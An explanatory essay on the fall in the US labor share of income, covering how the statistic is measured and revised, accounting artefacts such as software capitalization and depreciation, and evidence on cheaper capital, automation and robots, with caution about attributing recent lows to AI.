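# Why labor's share of income fell, and what the dispute teaches about attributing economic change to AI

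## What the labor share measures and how it has moved

The labor share is the percentage of an economy's income that workers receive as wages, salaries, bonuses and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and businesses. In the United States, the share stayed around 63% in the late 20th century. It fell after 2000, levelled off in the 2010s, and in 2026 reached its lowest values since the official series began in 1947. Economists disagree about why. They have blamed automation, dominant firms, market power, foreign trade, weaker unions and problems with the statistics themselves. Some have recently added artificial intelligence (AI), because the record lows coincided with the AI boom.

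### The accounts of one firm

If a bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year and buys $200,000 of flour, power and packaging from other firms, its value added (output minus purchased inputs) is $300,000. Its employees work 7,000 hours at $20 an hour, including benefits, for a total of $140,000. The owner also bakes for 2,000 hours a year but draws no wage, so calculating labor's share requires an estimate of what that work is worth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures in its quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026), assumes that proprietors earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. This values the owner's labor at $40,000 and brings total compensation to $180,000, so the bakery's labor share is 60% of value added.

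The other $120,000 mixes two kinds of income. Suppose that the ovens and premises are worth $600,000 and lose $30,000 of that each year through wear, and that investors would want 10% a year, or $60,000, to put their money into such a business. The capital has to earn these $90,000 to stay in place, and they make up the capital share, 30%. The profit share is the final $30,000, or 10%, which the owner keeps after paying for labor and capital in full. No ledger shows the line between the two, since nobody records the return that investors would have accepted. Economists have to estimate it. (They can also subtract the wear from value added before dividing, which gives a net labor share of 67% for the same bakery. The official US share is gross.)

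The share also equals pay per hour divided by value added per hour, here $20 divided by $33.33. It therefore falls whenever value added per hour grows faster than hourly pay, even if pay is rising. If the bakery's value added per hour rose by 10% and its hourly pay by 5%, the workers would earn more per hour, but their share would fall to 57%.

### Why economists expected a constant share

In 1817, David Ricardo called the division of income among landowners, capitalists and laborers the principal problem of political economy, and he expected the proportions to change as societies developed. The belief that labor's share is stable dates from the early 20th century. *The alleged stability of the labour share of income in macroeconomic theories* (Krämer, 2010) traces it to the British statistician Arthur Bowley, who found no important change in the proportion of earned income in Britain between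 1880 and 1924. Textbooks later called this stability Bowley's Law. Keynes gave the idea its authority in *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output* (1939), where he counted the stability among the best-established facts in economic statistics and called it "a bit of a miracle".

The evidence was weaker than that language suggests. Keynes took his two tables from the economist Michał Kalecki, who had compiled them from four authors who used different definitions. The tables covered only manual workers' wages, not salaries, and showed a British share between 40.7% and 43.7% from 1911 to 1935. Krämer also notes that Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, put the possible error in national income between the wars at up to 20%. With an error that large, a true share of 40% could appear as anything from 33% to 50%.

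A constant labor share nonetheless became a foundation of growth theory. In 1957 and 1961 Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, listed what he called stylized facts, broad regularities that a good model of growth ought to reproduce even if single years depart from them. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) restate the list in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*: the growth rates of output per worker and capital per worker have no trend, and neither do the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, or capital's share of GDP. If capital's share has no trend, labor's has none either. Kaldor wrote, in a passage that Smith (2019) quotes, that real wages must then rise in proportion to average productivity.

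The assumption of a constant share was also convenient. The Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard formula linking labor and capital to output, is popular partly because it yields constant shares, and economists who measure technological progress weight each input by its share of income. The assumption also had a political use, as an argument that unions were wasting their effort if they tried to raise labor's share, since it would never change in the long run.

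Robert Solow, another founder of growth theory, objected in 1958 that the miracle "may be an optical illusion". He argued that some stability in the national share is to be expected, because changes in different industries partly cancel out. If 35 industries of equal size had labor shares that each varied by about 3 percentage points, independently of one another, the national share would vary by only about half a point. Only a national share steadier than that would be evidence of a force that makes industries offset each other. Solow compared the US total for 1929 to 1954 with its industrial parts and found no such extra steadiness. Young (2005), in *One of the things we know that ain't so*, repeated the exercise with 35 industries from 1958 to 1996 and reached the same conclusion; the industries' shares tended to move together, which made the total less steady. On this evidence, the US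 labor share had been stable for a long time, but economists had no good reason to treat that stability as a law that would hold in the next century.

### The US series

BLS calculates its headline labor share for the nonfarm business sector, which accounted for about 76% of GDP in 2025. The sector leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. News reports often present the figure as a share of GDP or of all national income, as *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) did on the news site Axios. Figures for the whole economy are different. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, gives the Commerce Department's figure for pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, with 2026 on course to be the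 only year since 1929 below 50%. Because the 49.6% and the BLS figure have different denominators, the gap between them does not show a change over time.

Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, a primer by two economists, reports that labor's share in the BLS series averaged 63% from 1947 to 2000 and 57.2% from 2010 to early 2017. On the chart that Phillips published, the share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. The big drop came after 2000 and steepened during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a plateau in the 2010s and a second decline after the pandemic. By the time they wrote in June, the share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level.

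In September 2026, BLS announced a record low under the title *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). At the end of that month, the Commerce Department revised the national accounts back to 2021. The next BLS release, on November 5, put the third quarter at 53.0% and again called it the lowest in the series. Both statements were correct when BLS made them, because the revised indexes for labor costs and prices imply about 53.4% for the second quarter. The 52.8% figure is therefore out of date. BLS will revise the third-quarter figure on December 8.

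The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which gives the same series as yearly changes, shows the labor share 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is 1.6% of the share itself, or a little under one percentage point, from about 53.9% to 53.0%. In the November release, hourly compensation rose 4.5% over the year and productivity rose 2.1%, so labor cost per unit of output rose 2.4%. The price of that output rose 4.1%. Pay in dollars grew faster than productivity, but labor's share still fell because prices rose faster than labor cost per unit.

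A single low reading may also partly reflect the business cycle. Before 2000, the share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, it fell more steeply and never recovered the loss. The New York Fed researchers think the share has moved more like it did before 2000 since the pandemic, though if that pattern holds, only a longer expansion would bring it back up.

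*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis 2023) finds that practically all of the decline in the US labor share took place within industries, rather than through a shift in output toward industries with low labor shares. Such a shift would lower the national share even if no employer changed anything, because labor shares vary widely by industry. Between 1987 and 2021, they averaged 8% in real estate and 89% in health care. The share fell in 16 of the paper's 20 industries, with drops of more than 11 points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade. Liberty Street Economics also found that the decline since 2019 took place within industries. Explanations that rely only on shifts between sectors can therefore be set aside, although sales may still have moved between firms within an industry.

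### Other countries

Karabarbounis finds that the labor share has fallen in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, the exceptions being Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. The GDP-weighted average decline from 1980 to 2019 was 5.9 percentage points, but his data for that period cover only 27 countries, with about half of world output. A larger sample of 57 countries, with 85% of output, starts in 1995 and shows a decline of 2.6 points. He argues that the share is unlikely to have fallen for unrelated reasons in countries as different as India and the United States, which favors causes that operate everywhere, especially technology.

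That inference depends on the global fall being real, which economists dispute. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a survey of the research by Grossman and Oberfield (2022), calls the finding controversial and cites work by Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton. One difficulty is that some national statisticians leave the imputed rent on homes out of corporate income and others do not, so differences in corporate labor shares between countries may partly reflect differences in their housing markets.

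### The elasticity of substitution and the markup

Most explanations of the fall depend on one of two quantities. One is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift between capital and labor when their relative price changes. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and the elasticity is 1.5, firms raise capital per worker by about 17%. Their spending on capital then grows by about 5% relative to their spending on labor, so labor's share falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, they add only about 5% more capital per worker, the lower price outweighs the larger quantity, and labor's share rises. At exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the two effects cancel. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below. Cheaper equipment by itself can account for a falling labor share only if the elasticity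 exceeds 1, and Money and Banking points out that published estimates diverge.

The markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of producing one more unit. It enters the labor share through the firm's hiring decision. Write *w* for the hourly wage, *L* for hours, *p* for the price, *Y* for output and *m* for the extra output from one more hour of work. One more unit of output then costs *w/m* in labor, and with a markup of *μ* the price is *p = μw/m*. Solving for the wage gives *w = pm/μ*. Multiplying by hours and dividing by the value of output, *pY*, gives

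*wL/pY = (mL/Y)/μ*

The left side is the labor share. The term in brackets is the output elasticity of labor, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor with the same capital. The labor share therefore equals this elasticity divided by the markup.

In the bakery, labor accounts for $180,000 of the $270,000 that labor and capital cost together. If doubling both would double output, the output elasticity of labor is that fraction, 0.667. The markup, measured on value added, is 300/270, or 1.11, and dividing 0.667 by 1.11 gives the 60% labor share from before. That share could fall to 53.3% because the markup rose to 1.25, perhaps after a rival closed and the owner raised prices, or because the output elasticity fell to 0.593, perhaps after a machine took over shaping the loaves. Higher prices would double the profit share to 20%, whereas the machine would leave it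 at 10% and raise the capital share from 30% to almost 37%. To distinguish market power from automation in this way, one needs to know the required return on capital, which accounts do not record.

The relation assumes that the bakery pays the going wage. In Karabarbounis's fuller version, employers with power over wages pay workers less than they add to revenue. The labor share is then divided again, by the ratio of what workers add to what they earn. If workers add 5% more than they earn, the bakery's 60% becomes 57%. The output elasticity in his version also depends on the price and quality of capital, and on the markup itself, unless the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The possible causes are therefore hard to separate even in a textbook firm.

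Causes are even harder to separate in the national data. Grossman and Oberfield searched Google Scholar for works that mention the labor share and its decline, and found more than 12,000 from a single decade. They concluded that "we still do not have a firm grip" on why the share fell or whether the fall will last. That 25 years of study have not settled the question suggests it would also be hard to show that AI caused a later fall.

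## The case that much of the fall is a measurement artefact

To calculate labor's share of income, statisticians have to decide which income counts as pay and which spending counts as investment. When businesses change how they pay people or what kinds of equipment they buy, those decisions can make the recorded share fall even though workers receive as much as before. Several economists argue that this has happened in the United States, and that the true fall is smaller or less unusual than the official one.

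### Pay that the accounts miss

BLS values the work of the self-employed at employees' hourly pay, as with the baker's 2,000 hours. In effect, it takes employees' compensation as a percentage of value added, called the payroll share, and scales it up by hours:

*labor share = payroll share × (1 + hours of the self-employed / hours of employees)*

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, report that the self-employed worked about 14% of all hours in 1948 and 8.5% in 2012. As their share of hours fell, the formula credited them with less pay. From the 1948–87 average to the 2010–12 average, the published labor share fell by 6.4 percentage points, but the payroll share fell by only 3.9. The other 2.5 points came from the imputed pay of the self-employed, which fell from about 7.5% of value added to 5%. Yet proprietors' actual income, pay and profit together,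 fell only from 9.0% to 8.4%. Most of the drop in their imputed pay therefore came from the formula counting less of their income as pay.

The formula also implied, implausibly, that proprietors' capital earned a negative return in the 1980s. Elsby and colleagues conclude that it overstated labor's share at that time and so exaggerated the later fall. They tried two older methods. One assumes that proprietors' capital earns a normal return and counts the rest of their income as pay, which gives a fall of 3.6 points. The other divides proprietors' income between labor and capital in the same proportions as other income, which gives a fall of 4.7 points. By these comparisons, the BLS method produced between 27% and 44% of the published decline, and Elsby and colleagues summarize the effect as about a third.

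This correction can't explain much of the fall since then. The whole imputed component was only about 5% of value added in 2010–12, so it would have had to shrink almost to zero to account for the roughly 4 points the published share has lost since the 2010s.

Many economists avoid the problem by studying only corporations, where owners who work in the business draw a salary. But those owners can often choose how much of their income to call salary. If the baker incorporated and paid herself a salary of $40,000, the bakery's labor share would be 60%, as before. If she paid herself $20,000 and took the other $20,000 as profit, it would be 53.3%, even though her work and total income were the same. BLS would not correct for this, because it imputes pay only to owners of unincorporated businesses.

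According to Grossman and Oberfield, changes in US tax law gave owners a reason to relabel their pay as profit, and gave firms with high labor shares a reason to leave the corporate sector by becoming partnerships. They cite an estimate by Matthew Smith and co-authors (2021) that relabelling alone lowered the corporate sector's labor share by 1.6 percentage points. In earlier work, Smith and his co-authors argued that up to three-quarters of the profit of pass-through businesses, whose owners pay the tax on profits themselves, is really pay. Their evidence is that profits fall steeply after an owner retires or dies young. Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan regard the same profits as a return on "sweat equity", the value that owners have built up in the business through past work. On that view, some of the income is a return to capital.

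Andrea Eisfeldt and co-authors (2021), whose work Grossman and Oberfield also review, point out that the accounts record part of stock-based pay as capital income. The rest appears as labor income only after the stock vests and employees exercise their options, so recorded pay lags behind while grants are growing. If companies granted the same amount every year, old grants would soon mature as fast as companies made new ones, and the lag would disappear. With growth of 10% a year and a delay of four years, the accounts would show $68 of pay, valued at the date of the grant, for every $100 that companies granted.

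Stock pay can also push the recorded share up. Elsby and colleagues found that a few industries in investment banking and technology accounted for about half of the rise and fall in the payroll share between 1998 and 2003. The timing fits the dot-com boom, when employees in those industries held many stock options. So a decline measured from the peak around 2000 probably includes the end of a stock-market windfall that had little to do with how firms in general paid their workers.

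### Depreciation and housing

The official labor share is a share of gross income, which includes depreciation, the wear of capital, even though nobody can spend that amount. Suppose the bakery replaces some of its ovens with computerized equipment that wears out faster. Value added rises from $300,000 to $310,000, depreciation rises from $30,000 to $40,000, and total compensation stays at $180,000. The gross labor share falls from 60% to 58%. The net share, which excludes depreciation, stays at 67% because the extra $10,000 of value added only pays for replacing equipment.

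American businesses have moved toward computers, software and other assets that lose value quickly. The breakdown of income by Elsby and colleagues is consistent with a large role for depreciation. The payroll share fell by 3.9 percentage points, while the profit share rose by only half a point. A category combining depreciation, interest and rental income grew by 3.9 points, but the figures do not show how much of that growth was depreciation.

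Matthew Rognlie (2015) and Benjamin Bridgman (2018) both find that labor's share of net income is still within its historical range. Bridgman adds that the net share has not fallen in some other advanced economies. In the United States it has, and Grossman and Oberfield show that among nonfinancial corporations the gross and net shares both fell by 6 to 7 points between the 1980s and the 2010s. The two series differ mainly in their earlier history. The net share rose from 1940 to 1980 and then fell back to earlier levels, whereas the gross share was fairly stable until 2000 and then fell to new lows. Using net income therefore weakens the claim that the present level is unprecedented, but it still shows a US decline. Rognlie and Bridgman prefer the net share because they study workers' living standards and inequality. The gross share may be better for studying technology, if new technology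 raises output before depreciation.

Housing affects only some measures of labor's share. National accountants treat the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as a return on capital, but Rognlie objects that most of this income goes to workers. If rents rise, labor's share of the whole economy's income can fall even when the gains go to employees who own their homes. Housing cannot explain the record lows in the BLS series, which excludes such rent, but it does affect the Commerce Department's figure of 49.6%, which covers the whole economy.

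### Software as an investment

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles the national accounts, used to treat software and research as purchased inputs, like the bakery's flour. It reclassified software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013.

An economy might produce 100 of consumer goods and 10 of software for use by its firms, and pay 66 in wages, including the programmers' wages. If software is treated as an expense, the 10 is a purchased input and is excluded from value added. Value added is then 100, and the labor share is 66%. If software is treated as an investment, it counts as final output, so value added is 110 and the labor share is 60%. Wages are the same in both cases, so all of the additional 10 appears as capital income.

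BEA recalculated past years under the new rules, so the change altered the trend rather than leaving a sudden break in the series. If the same economy had earlier produced only 2 of software, with wages again at 66, its labor share would have been 66% under the old rules and 64.7% under the new ones. As software production grew from 2 to 10, the measured share would fall by almost 5 points under the new rules but would not change under the old ones.

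Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) recalculated the US labor share under the old accounting rules. Grossman and Oberfield summarize the result as a share that is still rather low but well within the range of the past century. This is probably the strongest accounting explanation, because it applies to every sector and its effect grows as software and research become more important.

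However, the 6.4-point fall that Elsby and colleagues studied was already present in data from before the 2013 revision, so the reclassification of research cannot have caused it. They also note that the revision had little effect on the trend, partly because BEA changed its treatment of pensions at the same time, which raised measured compensation. Treating software as investment is well justified, because software usually lasts for years, and a firm that spends 10 on it still owns something valuable when the year ends. Leaving the 10 out understates what the economy produced and what the owners of firms gained. The 60% is a real feature of that economy, even if workers have not lost anything.

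The net share, which subtracts depreciation from value added, is a compromise. If firms install new software worth 10 each year while old software worth 10 wears out, net value added is 100 and labor's net share is 66%, the same as under the old rules. If firms are still building up their stock and only 6 wears out, the net share is 63.5%. The corrections for software and depreciation therefore overlap, so adding them together would count some of the same money twice.

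### What remains after the corrections

Andrew Atkeson (2020) measures capital income in the corporate sector as what firms pay out to investors plus corporate taxes, a sum that is the same whether software is counted as an expense or an investment. By this measure, labor's share is low compared with the 1970s and 1980s but within its longer historical range. Koh and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion using a different method, as do Rognlie and Bridgman using net income.

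Most of these measures, then, still show a decline from the 1970s and 1980s. The payroll share is especially hard to dismiss. It requires no guess about the self-employed, and Elsby and colleagues explain that it rests mainly on employers' records covering 98% of payroll jobs. Relabelled salaries and unrecorded stock grants can still distort it, but it fell by 3.9 points, and the estimate for relabelling is 1.6 points in a somewhat different sector. It seems fair to conclude that accounting choices produced at least a third of the official decline up to the early 2010s, and perhaps half, and that several points remain for economic causes to explain. (Measurement error may also lie behind much of the income that economists can assign neither to labor nor to capital.)

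The latest of these estimates dates from 2021, so none of them covers the decline since the pandemic. But there are reasons to doubt that this decline is only an artefact. The 49.6% figure, which includes no imputed pay for the self-employed, is also at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) also reports that corporate profits have reached a record share of income. Faster depreciation would not produce that, because firms subtract depreciation before calculating profit. The treatment of software is harder to rule out as a cause, because the official series all count software as investment.

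### How the accounts record spending on AI

The software problem is likely to grow with AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, cites a BLS analysis in which software investment, used as a proxy for AI adoption, grew by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, much faster than investment in any other type of asset. In the example economy, raising software from 10 to 11 while wages stay at 66 lowers the labor share from 60% to 59.5%, even if AI has replaced no workers. If firms hired more programmers to write the additional software, wages would also rise, and the share would fall by less or not at all.

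The accounts also treat AI differently depending on how a firm obtains it. Developing a model, or buying software that will be used for years, counts as investment, while a monthly fee for access to someone else's model counts as an expense. Suppose the bakery spends $15,000 on AI to plan its orders and nothing else changes. If it buys the software outright, value added stays at $300,000 and the labor share at 60%. If it rents the service, its purchased inputs rise to $215,000, value added falls to $285,000, and the labor share rises to 63%, even though the bakers are paid the same.

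The rental fee cancels out in the national total because the $15,000 subtracted from the bakery's value added becomes part of the AI provider's revenue. The total still includes the provider's spending on developing models, which counts as investment and raises the economy's value added. AI could therefore lower the national labor share while appearing to raise the share in the industries that rent it. An economist comparing industries by their use of AI would have to know whether each one buys or rents it, or the comparison would partly measure that difference.

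### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Even with fixed definitions, revisions to recent figures can be larger than the movements that attract attention. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the labor share had fallen to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began. In May, Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported a record low of 54.1%. BLS told the outlet that it had revised the earlier 53.8% figure.

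In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) announced a further low of 52.9%, and the lows of September and November followed. The last column of the table shows the index the Bureau published in November, scaled so that the third quarter equals the announced 53.0%.

| Release in 2026 | Quarter | Announced as a record low | Same quarter on November data |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Q3 2025 | 53.8% | 53.9% |
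| March 5 | Q4 2025 | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| May | Q1 2026, first estimate | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| June 4 | Q1 2026, revised | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| August 6 | Q2 2026, first estimate | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| September 3 | Q2 2026, revised | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| November 5 | Q3 2026, first estimate | 53.0% | 53.0% |

The puzzle in May came mostly from revisions to the pay estimates. In January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that hourly compensation had grown at an annual rate of 2.9% in the third quarter of 2025. BLS raised this to 3.3% in March, and a later BLS table shows 6.2%. The fourth-quarter estimate rose too, from 5.7% to 6.3%, as CME Group reported in March. By May, BLS had also lowered its estimate of fourth-quarter output growth from 2.6% to 1.3%.

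Because these are annual rates, each revision changes the quarter's level by only about one-fourth as much. The two pay revisions raised the level of hourly compensation in the fourth quarter by about 0.8%, and the other revision lowered output by about 0.3%. If prices and hours did not change, the revisions raised the labor share by a little over 1%, or about 0.6 percentage points, from 53.8% to 54.4%. *Productivity*, Sethi's newsletter post on the May release, cites the same fourth-quarter figure from Bloomberg. The same calculation puts the third quarter of 2025 at about 54.2%. Both earlier quarters were now above 54.1%, so the first quarter of 2026 was a record low after all.

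It kept that value for about a month. In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of pay growth from 6.3% to 3.7% for the fourth quarter and from 3.1% to 2.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The estimated first-quarter labor share fell to 53.7%, and BLS again called it the lowest on record. The autumn revision of the national accounts then raised it to about 54.0%, slightly above the third quarter of 2025. On current data, the quarters that BLS announced as record lows in March, May and June were not record lows.

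The pay estimates change because compensation for the latest quarter comes from a monthly survey of employers, as Elsby and colleagues explain. Fuller payroll records arrive later and can change the estimate of pay growth considerably.

The revisions are large compared with the effects that analysts are trying to detect. Labor's share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, which is less than the revision to the fourth quarter of 2025 between March and May. If AI raised value added per hour by 1% in a year and none of the gain went into pay, labor's share would fall by about half a point. BLS has revised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 by roughly that amount. The fall over the year to the third quarter of 2026, a little under one point, is bigger than any of these revisions, but its end point is still a first estimate.

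## The case for automation and cheaper capital

Many economists think technology caused the fall that remains after these corrections, but they propose two different mechanisms. Machines may have become cheaper, so firms bought more of them, or machines may have become able to do work that only people could do before. Economists often call both automation. Grossman and Oberfield object because firms choose how many machines to buy, and that choice itself needs an explanation. Strictly speaking, automation is technology that lets capital perform tasks that workers used to perform, so a bakery that buys a second oven because ovens have become cheaper is not automating.

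### Cheaper capital

Karabarbounis and Neiman made the best-known case that cheaper capital lowered labor's share of income in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013). They used data from 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012. Labor's share of corporate value added fell from about 64% to 59% worldwide, and it trended down in 42 of the countries. Over the same period, investment goods such as machinery and computers became about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods.

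If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, as this explanation requires, the share should have fallen most in the countries where investment goods became cheaper fastest. Karabarbounis and Neiman tested this with the equation

*s/(1 − s) × %Δs = γ + (σ − 1) × %Δq + u*

Here *s* is a country's labor share, *q* is the relative price of investment goods, *σ* is the elasticity, and *u* covers other factors specific to the country. The constant *γ* captures whatever affected all countries alike. This guards against circular reasoning, because the method could have produced an elasticity below 1 even though both the labor share and the price of capital fell in most of the world.

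Their preferred estimate of the elasticity was 1.25. With a labor share of 64% and a 25% fall in the price of capital, the equation gives a fall of 0.36 × 0.25 × 25, or 2.25 percentage points, about half the actual decline. They also checked whether rising markups could have produced a false result. If the elasticity were 1 and markups had caused the decline, labor's and capital's shares would have fallen by the same percentage in each country, but they did not.

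The estimate is nevertheless unusual. Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that most earlier estimates are below 1. The relationship was also no longer statistically significant when they used labor shares for whole economies instead of corporate data. They have a good reason to prefer corporate data, since it avoids guesses about the self-employed, but a strong worldwide effect ought to show up in both.

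Grossman and Oberfield also object that many countries import most of their machinery, so opening to trade can make capital cheaper and change the demand for labor at the same time. They also note that investment goods were getting cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when labor's share was stable. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because in Karabarbounis and Neiman's data the price of investment goods fell by only about 2% a decade before 1980, compared with about 10% a decade afterwards. By their equation, three decades at the slower rate would have lowered labor's share by about half a percentage point, too little to notice.

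The most damaging criticism uses their own data. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, point out that firms respond to the yearly cost of using capital, which depends on both the price of the machine and the return savers require. The yearly cost and the machine's price move together only once the economy has adjusted to a change in prices. Glover and Short therefore added a term based on consumption growth to account for the adjustment period.

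Glover and Short first reproduced Karabarbounis and Neiman's results, which average 1.26 across four combinations of data. Adding the new term reduced the average to 1.11. Replacing the original statistical method, which gives little or no weight to unusual countries, with a more conventional one brought the average down to 1.07. In a separate test, Glover and Short kept the original method and price measure but required only 10 years of data per country instead of 15, and the estimate fell to 1.01. Their preferred average is 0.973, from roughly 80 countries. At that value, cheaper capital would have raised labor's share slightly.

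Even in the original sample, the simple correlation between the two trends is only 0.02 with one price series and 0.24 with the other. Measurement error could be pushing Glover and Short's estimates toward 1, although they chose their method partly to limit that. But with an elasticity of 1.11, cheaper capital would explain only about one of the five points. Cheaper capital probably explains little of the global fall, and the claim that it explains half is hard to defend.

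Joachim Hubmer (2020), whose work Grossman and Oberfield review, also offers some support. He separates equipment, which became much cheaper, from buildings, which did not, and finds that labor's share fell more in industries that relied heavily on equipment. But to extend this finding to the national share, he has to assume that capital and labor are gross substitutes in the economy as a whole, which is the point in dispute.

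### How automation lowers the share

Automation can lower labor's share whatever the elasticity is. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) shows why with a model in which production consists of tasks, each done by workers or machines. Suppose the bakery's work consists of ten equally valuable tasks, workers do six of them, and the owner makes no profit beyond the normal return on capital. If the elasticity is 1, each task always earns a tenth of value added, so the workers receive $180,000 of the $300,000, or 60%.

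A machine now takes over shaping the loaves. Workers do only five of the ten tasks, and their share of income falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

The machine also does the job more cheaply, so the bakery can produce and sell more. To do so, it needs workers for the five tasks that they still do. This is the productivity effect. If value added grows to $330,000, total pay falls to $165,000. If it grows to $390,000, total pay rises to $195,000, although labor's share is still only 50%. The workers as a group break even if value added grows to $360,000.

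Value added grows more when a machine saves more money. A machine that costs $29,000 and replaces $30,000 of labor displaces as many workers as one that costs $5,000, but it adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. In their model, machines that save little are more likely to lower pay than machines that save a lot.

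New tasks raise labor's share. The bakery might start designing cakes to order, which only people can do. The model keeps the total number of tasks fixed, so the new task replaces the oldest one, which a machine was doing. Workers again do six tasks out of ten, and their share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

Both of the technological explanations appear in the model's formula for the labor share:

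*labor share = 1 / [1 + (1 − Γ)/Γ × (R/W)^(1 − σ)]*

*Γ* is the portion of tasks that workers do, and *R* and *W* are the costs of capital and labor, each adjusted for its productivity. Cheaper capital reduces *R*, which can raise or lower labor's share depending on *σ*. Automation reduces *Γ*, which always lowers labor's share. The estimates of *σ* that count against cheaper capital as an explanation therefore do not count against automation.

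Displacement and reinstatement happened together in the nineteenth-century United States. As farmers adopted horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, labor's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Meanwhile, manufacturing and other industry created new kinds of jobs, and labor's share there rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Because production was also moving from farms to factories, the total demand for labor grew.

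### What the model finds in the US data

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to account for growth in the US wage bill per person, which is the total amount that employers pay workers divided by the population. They took the change in each industry's labor share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, assuming an elasticity of 0.8. They attributed the rest to a change in tasks, counting it as displacement where it was negative and as reinstatement where it was positive.

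| Contribution to growth of the US wage bill per person, % a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect (growth of GDP per person) | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total growth, including small effects of substitution and of shifts between industries | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the first four decades, new tasks offset automation almost exactly. After that, automation displaced labor faster and new tasks reinstated it more slowly. The net loss of 0.35% a year added up to about 10% of labor demand by 2017. With output held fixed, that lowers the labor share by 10%, or about 6 percentage points if the share starts at 60%. Changes in tasks would then account for nearly all of the US decline.

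However, the method makes such a result likely. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from falls in labor's share that they could not otherwise explain, rather than observing it directly. They acknowledge that rising markups, or employers' growing power to hold down wages, would distort the estimate. Growth in software investment might distort it too, because such investment lowers an industry's recorded labor share even when no worker loses a task.

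To support their interpretation, they compared the unexplained changes with direct signs of automation. Tasks shifted further against labor in industries that used more robots or had more routine jobs, and in manufacturing industries where more firms used automated machinery. Tasks shifted in labor's favor in industries with many new job titles. These relationships remained after they allowed for Chinese imports and for offshoring, the transfer of work to other countries. The unexplained changes therefore include some automation, but the correlations cannot show how much.

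Slow productivity growth is another difficulty for the theory. If machines took over tasks faster after 1987, one might expect output to have grown faster too, but growth in GDP per person fell by about a third. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that firms adopted too many "so-so technologies", which replace workers but raise productivity little, partly because US tax law subsidizes equipment and taxes employment. They also suggest that the creation of fewer new tasks reduced productivity gains. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because rapid automation is then compatible with either fast or slow growth.

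### Evidence from robots

Researchers can count industrial robots, which makes them easier to study than automation in general. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how widely the same industries used robots in Europe. The European figures help exclude local reasons for buying robots, such as a boom at a nearby factory.

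One more robot per thousand workers reduced the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan reports that this amounts to about 400,000 jobs nationally. The zones most exposed to robots had not been on a different path before 1990, and in an earlier draft Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to robots was only weakly related to Chinese imports, offshoring or other computer equipment. Grossman and Oberfield add that employment and wages rose in zones more exposed to growth in capital generally or in information technology. This contrast is some of the best evidence that replacing workers has different effects from giving them more equipment.

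It is only indirect evidence about labor's share, though, because no figures for the share exist for commuting zones. Lower pay and employment would leave the share unchanged if local output fell by the same percentage as total pay.

Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors (2021), as summarized by Grossman and Oberfield, found that robots had no harmful effect on total employment in German localities. In places more exposed to robots, manufacturing jobs grew more slowly and service jobs grew faster. Labor's share still fell there relative to less exposed places, so it can fall even when total employment does not.

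Studies of individual firms also link automation to a lower labor share. Anders Humlum (2019) found that Danish firms that adopted robots increased their total pay, but their sales grew more. These firms employed fewer production workers and more technical ones. Acemoglu and co-authors (2020) found that French firms that adopted robots also expanded and hired more people, but paid workers a smaller share of revenue. Koch and co-authors (2021) report a similar pattern in Spain for labor's share of costs.

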